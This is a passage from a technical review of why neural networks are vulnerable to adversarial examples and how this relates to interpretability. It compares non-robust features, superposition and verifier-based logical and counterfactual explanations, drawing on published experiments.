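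For the patient's purpose, this view implies that one should change the model before trying to explain it. Doing so lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for Ilyas and colleagues, and by 12.5 points on tissue images for Mouton and colleagues. The changed network still depends on fragile features, though less than before. When Crawford and colleagues allowed input changes of up to 32/255, they could alter the features of their adversarially trained network too, and its accuracy fell to 1.4%.

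## The view that packing many concepts into few dimensions makes models fragile and opaque

One explanation for adversarial examples is that models learn non-robust features from the data. A rival view attributes them to superposition, in which a network layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. On this view, superposition lets an attacker influence one concept through hundreds of others, and it also leaves single neurons without a clear meaning.

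### How concepts share dimensions

A layer with m neurons produces m numbers for each input, which form a vector h in a space of m dimensions. Much interpretability research assumes that the layer represents each concept, such as "dog snout" or "written in French", as a direction in that space. Under this assumption, h is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other, but a space with many dimensions has room for far more that are nearly at right angles.

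The smallest case has two concepts and one dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that stores the first concept as +1 and the second as −1. If the first has strength 0.8 and the second is absent, the stored value h is 0.8. The network reads the first concept as h and the second as −h, then replaces negative results with zero, which correctly gives 0.8 and 0. If both concepts have strength 0.8, they cancel out and the network outputs zero for both. But if each concept independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur together in only one input in 10,000, so storing twice as many concepts causes few errors.

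The ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the two concepts become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, while any purely linear readout misses at least half. Their survey also covers the competing definitions of superposition, but Elhage and colleagues' paper is a better starting point.

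For the general case, give each concept i a direction vᵢ of length 1 and a strength aᵢ. The network reads concept j by multiplying its direction with the whole vector:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is concept j's own strength. The sum is interference from the other concepts present, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with j.

Suppose a layer stores 1,001 concepts in 286 dimensions. If it spreads their directions as evenly as possible, any two typically overlap by about 0.05, positive or negative. An ordinary input might contain ten concepts at strength 1, each of which shifts the network's reading for an absent concept j up or down by 0.05. These shifts mostly cancel, leaving a reading of around 0.16 in either direction. If the network ignores any reading up to 0.4, it falsely detects j only when all ten overlaps are positive, which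 happens about once in a thousand such inputs.

Suppose an attacker can change the strength of each concept by at most 0.04. Raising j alone produces a reading of 0.04, which the network filters out, but raising the 500 or so concepts that overlap positively with j adds 500 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading, as much as if j were fully present. Sparse data almost never contain this combination, so ordinary training does little to protect the network against it.

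The same packing makes neurons hard to interpret. With 1,001 concepts and 286 neurons, most concepts can't have a neuron to themselves, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition also makes it harder to look for directions instead of neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer without superposition, a researcher could find one concept's direction, subtract it from h and continue with the remainder, but with superposition, subtracting one direction also removes part of the others. This is an obstacle to their goal of listing every concept in a network, which would help to show that the network won't do certain harmful things.

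Removing superposition would not be enough to make neurons readable. Even if a layer represents its concepts as directions at right angles to each other, so that none interfere, each neuron still mixes several concepts when those directions don't line up with individual neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes of this mixing, such as training with random noise.

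### Evidence from small networks

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built networks whose concepts they chose themselves. The input x gives the strength of each concept. The network compresses x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset that can filter out weak interference. The columns of W are the concepts' directions. When most concepts were present in every input, the network kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As each concept appeared in fewer inputs, the network packed in more concepts.

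In this network, the matrix WᵀW shows how each output depends on each input. Without superposition, the row for the first concept is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the row has small non-zero entries after the 1, which an attacker can exploit. More data would not remove them, because packing remains the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks to change inputs by up to 10% of the average input's length and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of concepts per dimension, measured as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of dimensions.

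In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition would also explain why robust networks are less accurate and more interpretable, and perhaps why attacks transfer between networks. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how many adversarial examples it causes in practice. Adversarial training reduced superposition in their networks, but eliminating it required training against perturbations with a norm 80% of the input's.

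Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire tested the stronger claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They used the same kind of network, with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. In the densest data, every concept was present in every input, and in the sparsest, each was present in 10% of inputs. Sparser data led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, apart from a dip where the network arranged its concepts in opposite pairs. To vary robustness, they then trained new networks on an even mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer concepts per dimension than ordinarily trained ones. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

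The first intervention is a less direct test because changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the networks are attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through. The second intervention avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on data of equal sparsity. In that comparison, adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

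To test a real network, Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, each against attacks of a different size. They fitted sparse autoencoders to four stages of each version. With the same number of non-zero entries allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer and less entangled concepts should be easier to rebuild. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also confine the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the concepts overlapped.

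Their other finding on ResNet18 bears more directly on the mechanism. At the last stage, an ordinary image made an average of 126 autoencoder entries non-zero. An image attacked with projected gradient descent made 351 non-zero, as expected if the attack works through many concepts at once. The single-step attack raised the average only to 128.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the account, and its fourth section is the best place to study the mechanism. In its toy classification task, each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A network compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and scores class c as w_c·h. The researchers can recompute the right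 answer after any change to the input, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer.

Suppose the attacker wants to move the network from class s to class t. A change δ in the input alters the difference between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ = δ·Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

For a δ of fixed length, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), so that is the best attack. In a trained network, the direction that writes a class's evidence into h nearly matches the direction w_c that reads it out. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), including classes that are neither the source nor the target.

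Two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions can have different weaknesses, depending on how the class directions are arranged. Suppose class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1), so that an attack from 1 to 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has direction (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with the push is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has direction (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, and the attack lowers that evidence sharply.

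Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which does not explicitly use the overlaps. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0 for random directions.

These numbers are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because in a linear network Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the score difference, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. The formula and the attack should therefore agree even in a network with no packing. The formula does explain where the gradient comes from, but showing that packing makes the network vulnerable requires experiments that change the packing.

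In one such experiment, the network had as many dimensions as classes and learned to put all the classes at right angles to one another. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Another experiment varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
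| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

No attack succeeded with one class per dimension, but the figures for that setup still fall short of 100%. The missing cases may be inputs that the network already got wrong, or ones where the change altered the right answer. The number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, although more classes do make the task harder. The network was left with 87.2% accuracy for ten classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions.

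Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This is the cleanest of their tests because it changes the overlaps of a single class within one network.

### Why attacks transfer

If overlaps determine the best attack, the same attacks should work on two networks with the same overlaps, even if their neurons differ. Rotating all the directions in a layer together changes what each neuron does but not the overlaps, so the best attack stays the same.

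Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which classes tended to appear together in an input. With independent classes, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. When classes came in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. For networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' overlap patterns was 0.18 with independent classes, 0.47 with pairs and 0.92 with the circle.

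Casper accepted that attacks might transfer because networks trained on the same task acquire the same faults. The toy networks show one way this could happen. Which concepts occur together in the data determines how the network packs them, and the packing determines the fault.

Image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged its ten classes similarly each time, for example with "cat" near "dog". A network pretrained on millions of other images arranged the classes in a different order on each run, probably because it hardly ever confused them. If overlaps between classes govern transfer, attacks should transfer less well between pretrained networks.

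### What happens in image classifiers

To test whether the geometry matters in real classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a layer with only a few dimensions just before the class scores. They then attacked the networks with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel and recorded how much each attack changed the score of every class. For instance, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

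The overlaps between the final layer's weights should predict these side effects. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured effects on CIFAR-10, excluding the source and target classes, and the accuracy from a related set of runs.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
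| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The falling correlation fits the account, since classes that barely overlap should have few side effects on each other. The poor accuracy in two dimensions doesn't explain the fall, because ResNet-50, a different design, kept 94.5% accuracy with two dimensions and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened.

The last column is a problem for any claim that this packing makes the classifier vulnerable. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed most of the overlap between classes, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that robustness did not follow ordinary accuracy, and reasonably conclude that reduced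 capacity isn't the only cause of vulnerability. But robustness did not follow the packing either. The overlaps in the final layer predict the side effects of an attack but don't explain why it succeeds. Superposition in earlier layers or non-robust features might explain that.

Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also produced the effect in a transformer without the inserted layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This common training technique may therefore cause packing in layers that look wide enough to avoid it.

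### Objections and replies

Superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples in toy networks, but Stevinson and colleagues say it isn't necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of handwritten digits was easy to attack, although it had no hidden layer where concepts could be packed together. The attack added up small contributions from pixels rather than from overlapping concepts.

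Casper objected, among other things, that the original evidence from Elhage and colleagues was only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not they overlap. The later toy experiments largely resolve this objection, especially the one that kept a single class at right angles to the others.

He also objected to the measure of concepts per dimension. In many networks, doubling all the weights of a layer would quadruple the measure without changing any classification. This can't happen in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, because it uses the same matrix to write and read concepts. Doubling that matrix would make the rebuilt values about four times too large, and training would correct it. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for single concepts that doesn't depend on scale, and it broadly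 agrees with the first. Outside toy networks, though, Casper's doubt is justified. When Bereska and colleagues applied the original measure to the weights of sparse autoencoders, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the true values ranged from 1 to 4.

Casper's main evidence against the account was a 2022 report by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks are more robust. This counts against the account only if narrow layers have more superposition. One objection is that a deep, narrow network may have just as many neurons in total as a wide one and needn't hold every concept in every layer. Casper answered that if a layer carries a given amount of information about an input, a thinner layer must carry more of it per neuron. That is true, but thin layers may not carry as much information as wide ones, and settling the issue would require measuring superposition in both kinds of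 network.

Bereska and colleagues measure superposition directly, and their results are the most serious evidence against the simple version of the account. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer and compute each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of concepts is then F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). If four entries share the activation equally, F is 4, and if one entry has nearly all of it, F is close to 1. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

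If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce F. It reduced F by up to 60% in small networks that sorted images into ten classes. With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value, even though the networks became more robust. Networks with 8 hidden neurons lost concepts under adversarial training, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost concepts and later ones gained many.

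Defenders of the account can reply in part that a wide network with an easy task may have dimensions to spare, and so could add concepts without making them overlap. This is hard to rule out using F, because its absolute value depends on the size of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it mainly for comparisons. Gorton and Lewis also found that networks with equal amounts of superposition can differ in robustness, so a defender could argue that the pattern of overlaps matters too. But that argument gives up the simple prediction that less packing means more robustness, and nobody can yet measure the full pattern in a real network.

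### How to separate packing from non-robust features

Both accounts predict that robust networks will be less accurate and easier to interpret, so finding those effects again won't decide between them. The accounts may also be compatible, and the main experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* was meant to show how. A toy network received 30 strong concepts, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to at most 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak concepts at all four levels of sparsity. This result was close to guaranteed, because the attack could move the input by a tenth of its average length, or roughly 1, which is five times the largest value of any weak concept. A network trained against that attack had little to gain from keeping the weak concepts.

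The accounts differ about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by the data and the threat model, so a network that used one would be fragile however many dimensions it had. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust when it has its own direction and fragile when it overlaps with others. A decisive experiment would vary the two causes separately, using data with a known list of features, with and without non-robust ones, and networks with and without enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. If non-robust features cause fragility, the network with enough dimensions should still fail on data that contains them. If packing causes it, the network with too few dimensions should fail even on data without them.

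Toy experiments show that packing and weak features can each make a model easy to attack without the other. Tsipras and colleagues studied linear classifiers that had no packing but were easy to attack because they used many weak features. In Stevinson and colleagues' networks, packing alone had the same effect, even though there was clear evidence for every class. No one knows how much each cause contributes in a real network. Measuring that would require removing packing throughout the network while keeping its data and accuracy the same, and no method exists for this. The nearest attempt so far widened one layer of a vision transformer, which left the network almost as fragile as before.

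A second test would examine the features themselves. If packing is to blame, a good enough sparse autoencoder should break an attack down into recognisable concepts, each slightly raised or lowered, because packing can hide concepts that people would understand. If non-robust features are to blame, some of the features it finds should help predict the labels of ordinary images but mean nothing to people. The shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such features exist. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from attacks because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. But they also describe the attacked features as unrelated to the target except through superposition, and it is hard to see how a new network could learn to recognise real cats from features unrelated to cats.

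The two accounts imply different ways of making a network explainable. If non-robust features make it opaque, it has to be retrained before anyone can explain it in familiar terms. If packing makes it opaque, a researcher can unpack its concepts with a sparse autoencoder without retraining it. That would make the network easier to understand but no harder to attack, because its concepts would still overlap.

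## The view that explanations and adversarial examples answer one question

Researchers in logic and software verification mostly treat a neural network as a function from inputs to outputs and ignore its internal features. They take "Why this output?" to mean "Which parts of the input were enough to determine it?" They also ask which parts could be altered to change the output. A complete answer to either question determines the answer to the other. Adversarial examples are altered inputs that change the output, so a program that searches for them can also produce explanations.

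In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) traces this approach to two research teams that independently wanted a formal alternative to methods like LIME. He objects that the popular methods offer no logical guarantee, so an explanation of a refused loan may fit an approved application equally well. The survey also covers how the approach works for decision trees and other models besides neural networks.

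### Sets that settle an answer and sets that can change it

Suppose a model gives the answer c to an input v.

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the answer. As long as these features keep their values in v, the model answers c whatever values the others take.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the answer. If all other features keep their values in v, some new values for this set lead to a different answer.

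"Minimal" means that the set loses this property if any feature is removed.

For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x₁) and either owns a home (x₂) or has a guarantor (x₃). The rule is "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", and an applicant with all three is the input (1, 1, 1). Income and a home together guarantee approval, as do income and a guarantor, so the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Losing the income would lead to a refusal, as would losing both the home and the guarantor, so the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

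Each list can be worked out from the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. For example, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. An abductive explanation must hit every contrastive set because, if it missed one, all the features in that set would be free to vary, and changing them could alter an answer that was supposed to be fixed.

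SHAP gives less information about this rule. If a missing feature counts as 0, its attributions are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for home and guarantor. A model that added the three features with those weights would get the same attributions, so the attributions don't show that a home and a guarantor can replace each other.

Even models that people can read may need this kind of analysis. Suppose a decision tree for the same rule checks for a home, then an income. An applicant with a home but no income follows the path "home, no income, refuse", although the missing income alone is enough for refusal. Marques-Silva reports that such paths can contain any number of redundant conditions.

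### Explanations within a distance

These definitions are too strict for images. An abductive explanation has to hold for every value of the free pixels, including values that draw a different digit over the original. Computing these explanations was also too slow, and until 2023 it was limited to networks with a few tens of ReLUs.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore borrowed the distance limit from research on attacks. A set X of features is now sufficient if

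the model answers c for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X.

A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. A distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be altered to change the answer while the input stays within ε of v. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that the hitting-set duality still holds. Their paper is the one to read first on this view, because its third section gives the definitions and its fourth gives the algorithms.

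A contrastive explanation exists exactly when some input within ε of v gets a different answer, and the features in which that input differs from v include such an explanation. Verification researchers call any such input an adversarial example, even if the right answer has changed too. The term usually requires the right answer to stay the same, so "counterexample" is a better word for what their programs find.

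The earlier linear classifier, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, shows how much ε matters. Its score at (1, 1, 1) is 1.5, and the free features can lower it by up to ε times the sum of their absolute weights. The answer changes once this reduction reaches 1.5.

| ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | the empty set |
| 0.45 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |
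| 0.7 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | {1} and {2, 3} |
| 0.8 | {1} | {1} |
| 1.2 | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
| 4 | {1}, {2} and {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The empty set at ε = 0.4 means that no feature has to stay fixed, because no permitted change alters the answer. An empty explanation is therefore a certificate of robustness. The first feature still contributes 2 to the score, so an empty explanation does not mean that the features had no influence. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a distance-restricted abductive explanation as a sufficient reason for the model not to have an adversarial example. This is accurate but narrower than what most people mean by "why", since the explanation is empty wherever the model is robust around an input.

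In the row for ε = 0.45, an attack has to change all three features, so fixing any one of them stops it. {3} is therefore as valid an explanation as {1}, even though the third feature has a quarter of the first one's weight. Each explanation is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the answer from changing. Unlike SHAP, these explanations don't rank features by influence.

### From verifier to explanation

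The standard algorithm for finding an abductive explanation needs a robustness verifier, a program that either finds a counterexample within ε or proves that none exists. The verifier must also be able to hold chosen features fixed.

1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in v.
2. Free one feature, along with any that earlier rounds left free.
3. Ask the verifier whether a counterexample now exists.
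4. If it does, fix the feature again for good. If it does not, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed are the explanation.

For the loan rule, freeing the income allows a refusal, so the income stays fixed. Freeing the home cannot change the decision while the guarantor is fixed, so the home stays free. Freeing the guarantor as well allows (1, 0, 0), an applicant the bank would refuse, so the guarantor stays fixed. The result is {1, 3}. If the guarantor had been tested before the home, the result would have been {1, 2}.

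The final set is minimal because freeing more features can only create counterexamples, so a feature that the algorithm fixed early on would still allow a counterexample if it were freed at the end. But a minimal set isn't always the smallest one. In the linear example with ε = 0.7, freeing feature 1 first gives {2, 3}, while freeing it last gives {1}. Whoever controls the order therefore has some choice over which explanation to present.

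An ordinary attack such as projected gradient descent can't replace the verifier, because it may miss a counterexample, and the algorithm would then free a feature that should stay fixed. If the algorithm keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier runs out of time, the final set is still sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary.

Verifiers often run out of time because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A typical verifier computes a lower bound on the margin between the original class and the closest other class over all permitted inputs. A positive bound proves that no counterexample exists. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats each sign as a separate case, where that ReLU is linear. This tightens the bounds, but the number of cases can double with every split.

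### How far the method scales

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the algorithm on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, so an explanation took five queries, one per input. An image has hundreds of pixels, so it would need hundreds of queries. Wu, Wu and Barrett applied the method to images in *VeriX* (2023), and their later program, VeriX+, uses fewer queries by testing pixels in batches.

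The order in which a program frees the pixels greatly affects the size of the explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders on a network with 20 ReLUs that recognises traffic signs. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order, 357 with VeriX+'s and 352 with the paper's own best order.

Recent work reduces the computation that the queries need in three ways. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) runs them on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that contains the original network's score. In the paper's toy example, fixing two of the three inputs confines the original network's scores for the two classes to 15–22 and 46–55. Merging three hidden neurons widens these ranges to 12–28 and 31–59, which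 still do not overlap, so the two inputs provably determine the predicted class. With only one input fixed, the merged network gives 4–28 and 17–59. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish whether one input is enough, and the method undoes part of the merging. The new ranges, 8–22 and 37–55, do not overlap, so one input is enough.

On three image datasets, this cut the average time per explanation by 36% to 56%. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, the explanations had 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 when all queries used the full network.

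De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, reuses work between queries because each query differs from the last by only a few pixels. It keeps the verifier's earlier case splits and starts each new search from the input that came closest to changing the answer last time, varying only the newly freed pixels. On MNIST with a 20-ReLU network, FaVeX averaged 21 seconds, compared with 183 seconds for testing pixels one by one with the same verifier.

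*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately can't justify this, because two pixels that don't change the answer alone may change it together. The method replaces the network with linear bounds on its scores, calculates the most that each pixel could reduce the margin, and frees a batch only if the total stays within the margin. The same calculation works for the linear classifier above, where the margin is 1.5. In a deep network the bounds are loose at first, so the method limits how many pixels may change at once and recomputes the bounds after each batch.

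On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, this gave explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. On a fully connected network for the same task, however, the explanations were larger than VeriX+'s, at 333 pixels compared with 313.

The table gives average results on MNIST.

| Work | Network | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
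|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues, finished with VeriX+ | 20 ReLUs | 0.05 | 224 | 14 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 20 ReLUs | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 100 ReLUs | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues | 1,400 sigmoid neurons | 0.01 | 204 | limit of 100 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | 3-layer convolutional | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
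| De Palma and colleagues | 7-layer convolutional, about 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

Explanation sizes are not comparable between papers because the networks, training and ε differ. Boumazouza and colleagues also averaged only over images where the network was not robust, which excludes empty explanations.

The result for 230,000 ReLUs is the most impressive, but it required a weaker definition. When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the standard algorithm fixes that pixel again, so few pixels are free to vary in later searches. On the largest network, the standard algorithm took four hours per image and found no counterexamples, so every pixel in its explanations was there because of a timeout. De Palma and colleagues instead let undecided pixels vary in later queries, and sort pixels into those proved safe to vary, those that produced a counterexample, and those still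 undecided. On average over just three images, 207 of the 457 pixels had produced a counterexample and 249 were undecided.

An explanation that fixes some pixels and limits each of the others can only describe a box of inputs. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes this restriction with Craig interpolation, which extracts a general condition from a logical proof. Once explanations can have any shape, the method can also fix which neurons are active. It can explain deep networks that earlier logical methods couldn't handle.

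### What the guarantee costs

Ordinary methods are faster but usually fail the formal test. Bassan and colleagues checked two methods that search for sufficient sets of features by sampling. The sets from Anchors, which LIME's creators developed as its successor, were sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The other method, SIS, did worse on all three. The test is strict because one counterexample anywhere within ε makes a set fail, while Anchors is only designed to find sets that are sufficient with high probability. But anyone who needs a guarantee can't rely on either method.

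Verified explanations still take far too much computation for most models in use. The seven-layer network has 17 million parameters, and its developers trained it to be easy to verify. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where the exact method ran out of time or memory. Their method took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. Depending on the configuration, it freed 241 or 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, so the explanation still included more than half of the image.

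An explanation that lists 457 of 784 pixels is correct but hard to use, because it barely narrows down which part of the image matters. The subset that produced counterexamples may be more useful. In one example from De Palma and colleagues, these pixels covered a small part of the image and pointed to a recognisable way of turning one digit into another.

The dependence on ε is a deeper problem, because the question "why this answer?" doesn't determine what ε should be. De Palma and colleagues trained networks to withstand changes of 0.2 on MNIST, then explained their answers with ε set to 0.25. If ε had been well below 0.2, many explanations would probably have been empty. A larger ε adds features to the explanation, but it also allows inputs that no longer show the same thing as the original.

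Training cannot make every explanation empty, however. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that any classifier with at least two possible answers has a boundary between them, and that for any ε, some inputs lie close enough to the boundary for a change within ε to alter their class. The paper concludes that certifying robustness is futile and that verifiers are better used for computing explanations. The first conclusion goes too far, because a certificate for one photograph applies only to inputs near it. But the argument does mean that explanation and vulnerability can't be fully separated, since a contrastive explanation exists only where some change to the input can alter the answer.

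The definitions so far treat every change of answer alike, so a counterexample that turns a stop sign into a "no passing" sign counts as much as one that turns it into a 60 km/h limit, which is more dangerous. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets the user name the dangerous class. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the original class and the dangerous one. It then looks for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without the dangerous class overtaking the original. The resulting explanation has the form "even if these pixels change, the network will still rank 'stop' above '60'". It covers only that pair, so a third class could still overtake both.

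### Counterfactual explanations as attacks

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find these values by solving

minimise λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) over x′,

where f is the model's output, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance from the original input. They raise λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d, they add up the changes to all features after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data.

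Projected gradient descent solves a similar problem, except that it limits the distance instead of penalising it, and any wrong answer counts as a success. Neither difference is essential, since many attacks aim at a particular class, and Carlini and Wagner's attack also minimises the sum of a distance and a penalty for missing the target.

The choice of distance makes a more visible difference. In the linear example, an attacker who can change every feature by the same amount moves all three by 0.43. Wachter and colleagues' distance adds up the changes, so it favours changing only the feature that moves the score most per unit. If all three features vary equally, the counterfactual lowers the first by 0.75 and leaves the others unchanged. "You would have been refused if your first feature had been 0.25" is much easier to understand than a list of three small changes.

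Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) worked out how close the two kinds of search are in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. For a linear model with weights w, they replaced d with squared Euclidean distance and let λ multiply the distance instead of the loss. The counterfactual then changes the input by

m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²),

where m is the difference between the desired score and the current one. When the desired score is zero and λ shrinks towards zero, this becomes the shortest step to the decision boundary. DeepFool, a standard attack, takes exactly that step. In the linear example, it changes the three features by about −0.57, +0.29 and −0.14.

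Pawelczyk and colleagues proved upper limits on how far apart the results of the two searches can be when the model is only approximately linear near the input. They then ranked the features in real datasets by how much each method changed them. The rankings agreed best when the counterfactual search and the attack were of the same type, such as when both followed gradients or both stayed close to the data. A method's purpose therefore seems to affect its results less than the way it searches.

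Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2022) that the two nevertheless differ. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual only has to get a different answer, whether right or wrong. Wachter and colleagues' applicant, for example, would have received the loan with a higher income. That counterfactual is also an adversarial example only if the applicant would still default at the higher income, because the approval would then be a mistake. Freiesleben also argues that closeness to the original input matters more for counterfactuals. An attacker can accept a larger change than necessary if it goes unnoticed, but a counterfactual explanation loses much of its point if a far smaller change would have been enough.

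His distinction is convincing, and it also applies to the logical methods. Neither a verifier nor a gradient search determines the correct class of a changed input, so neither can show whether the model made a mistake or the class really changed. The searches are the same, but interpreting a result requires knowledge about the world that the model doesn't contain.

### When a counterfactual is bad advice

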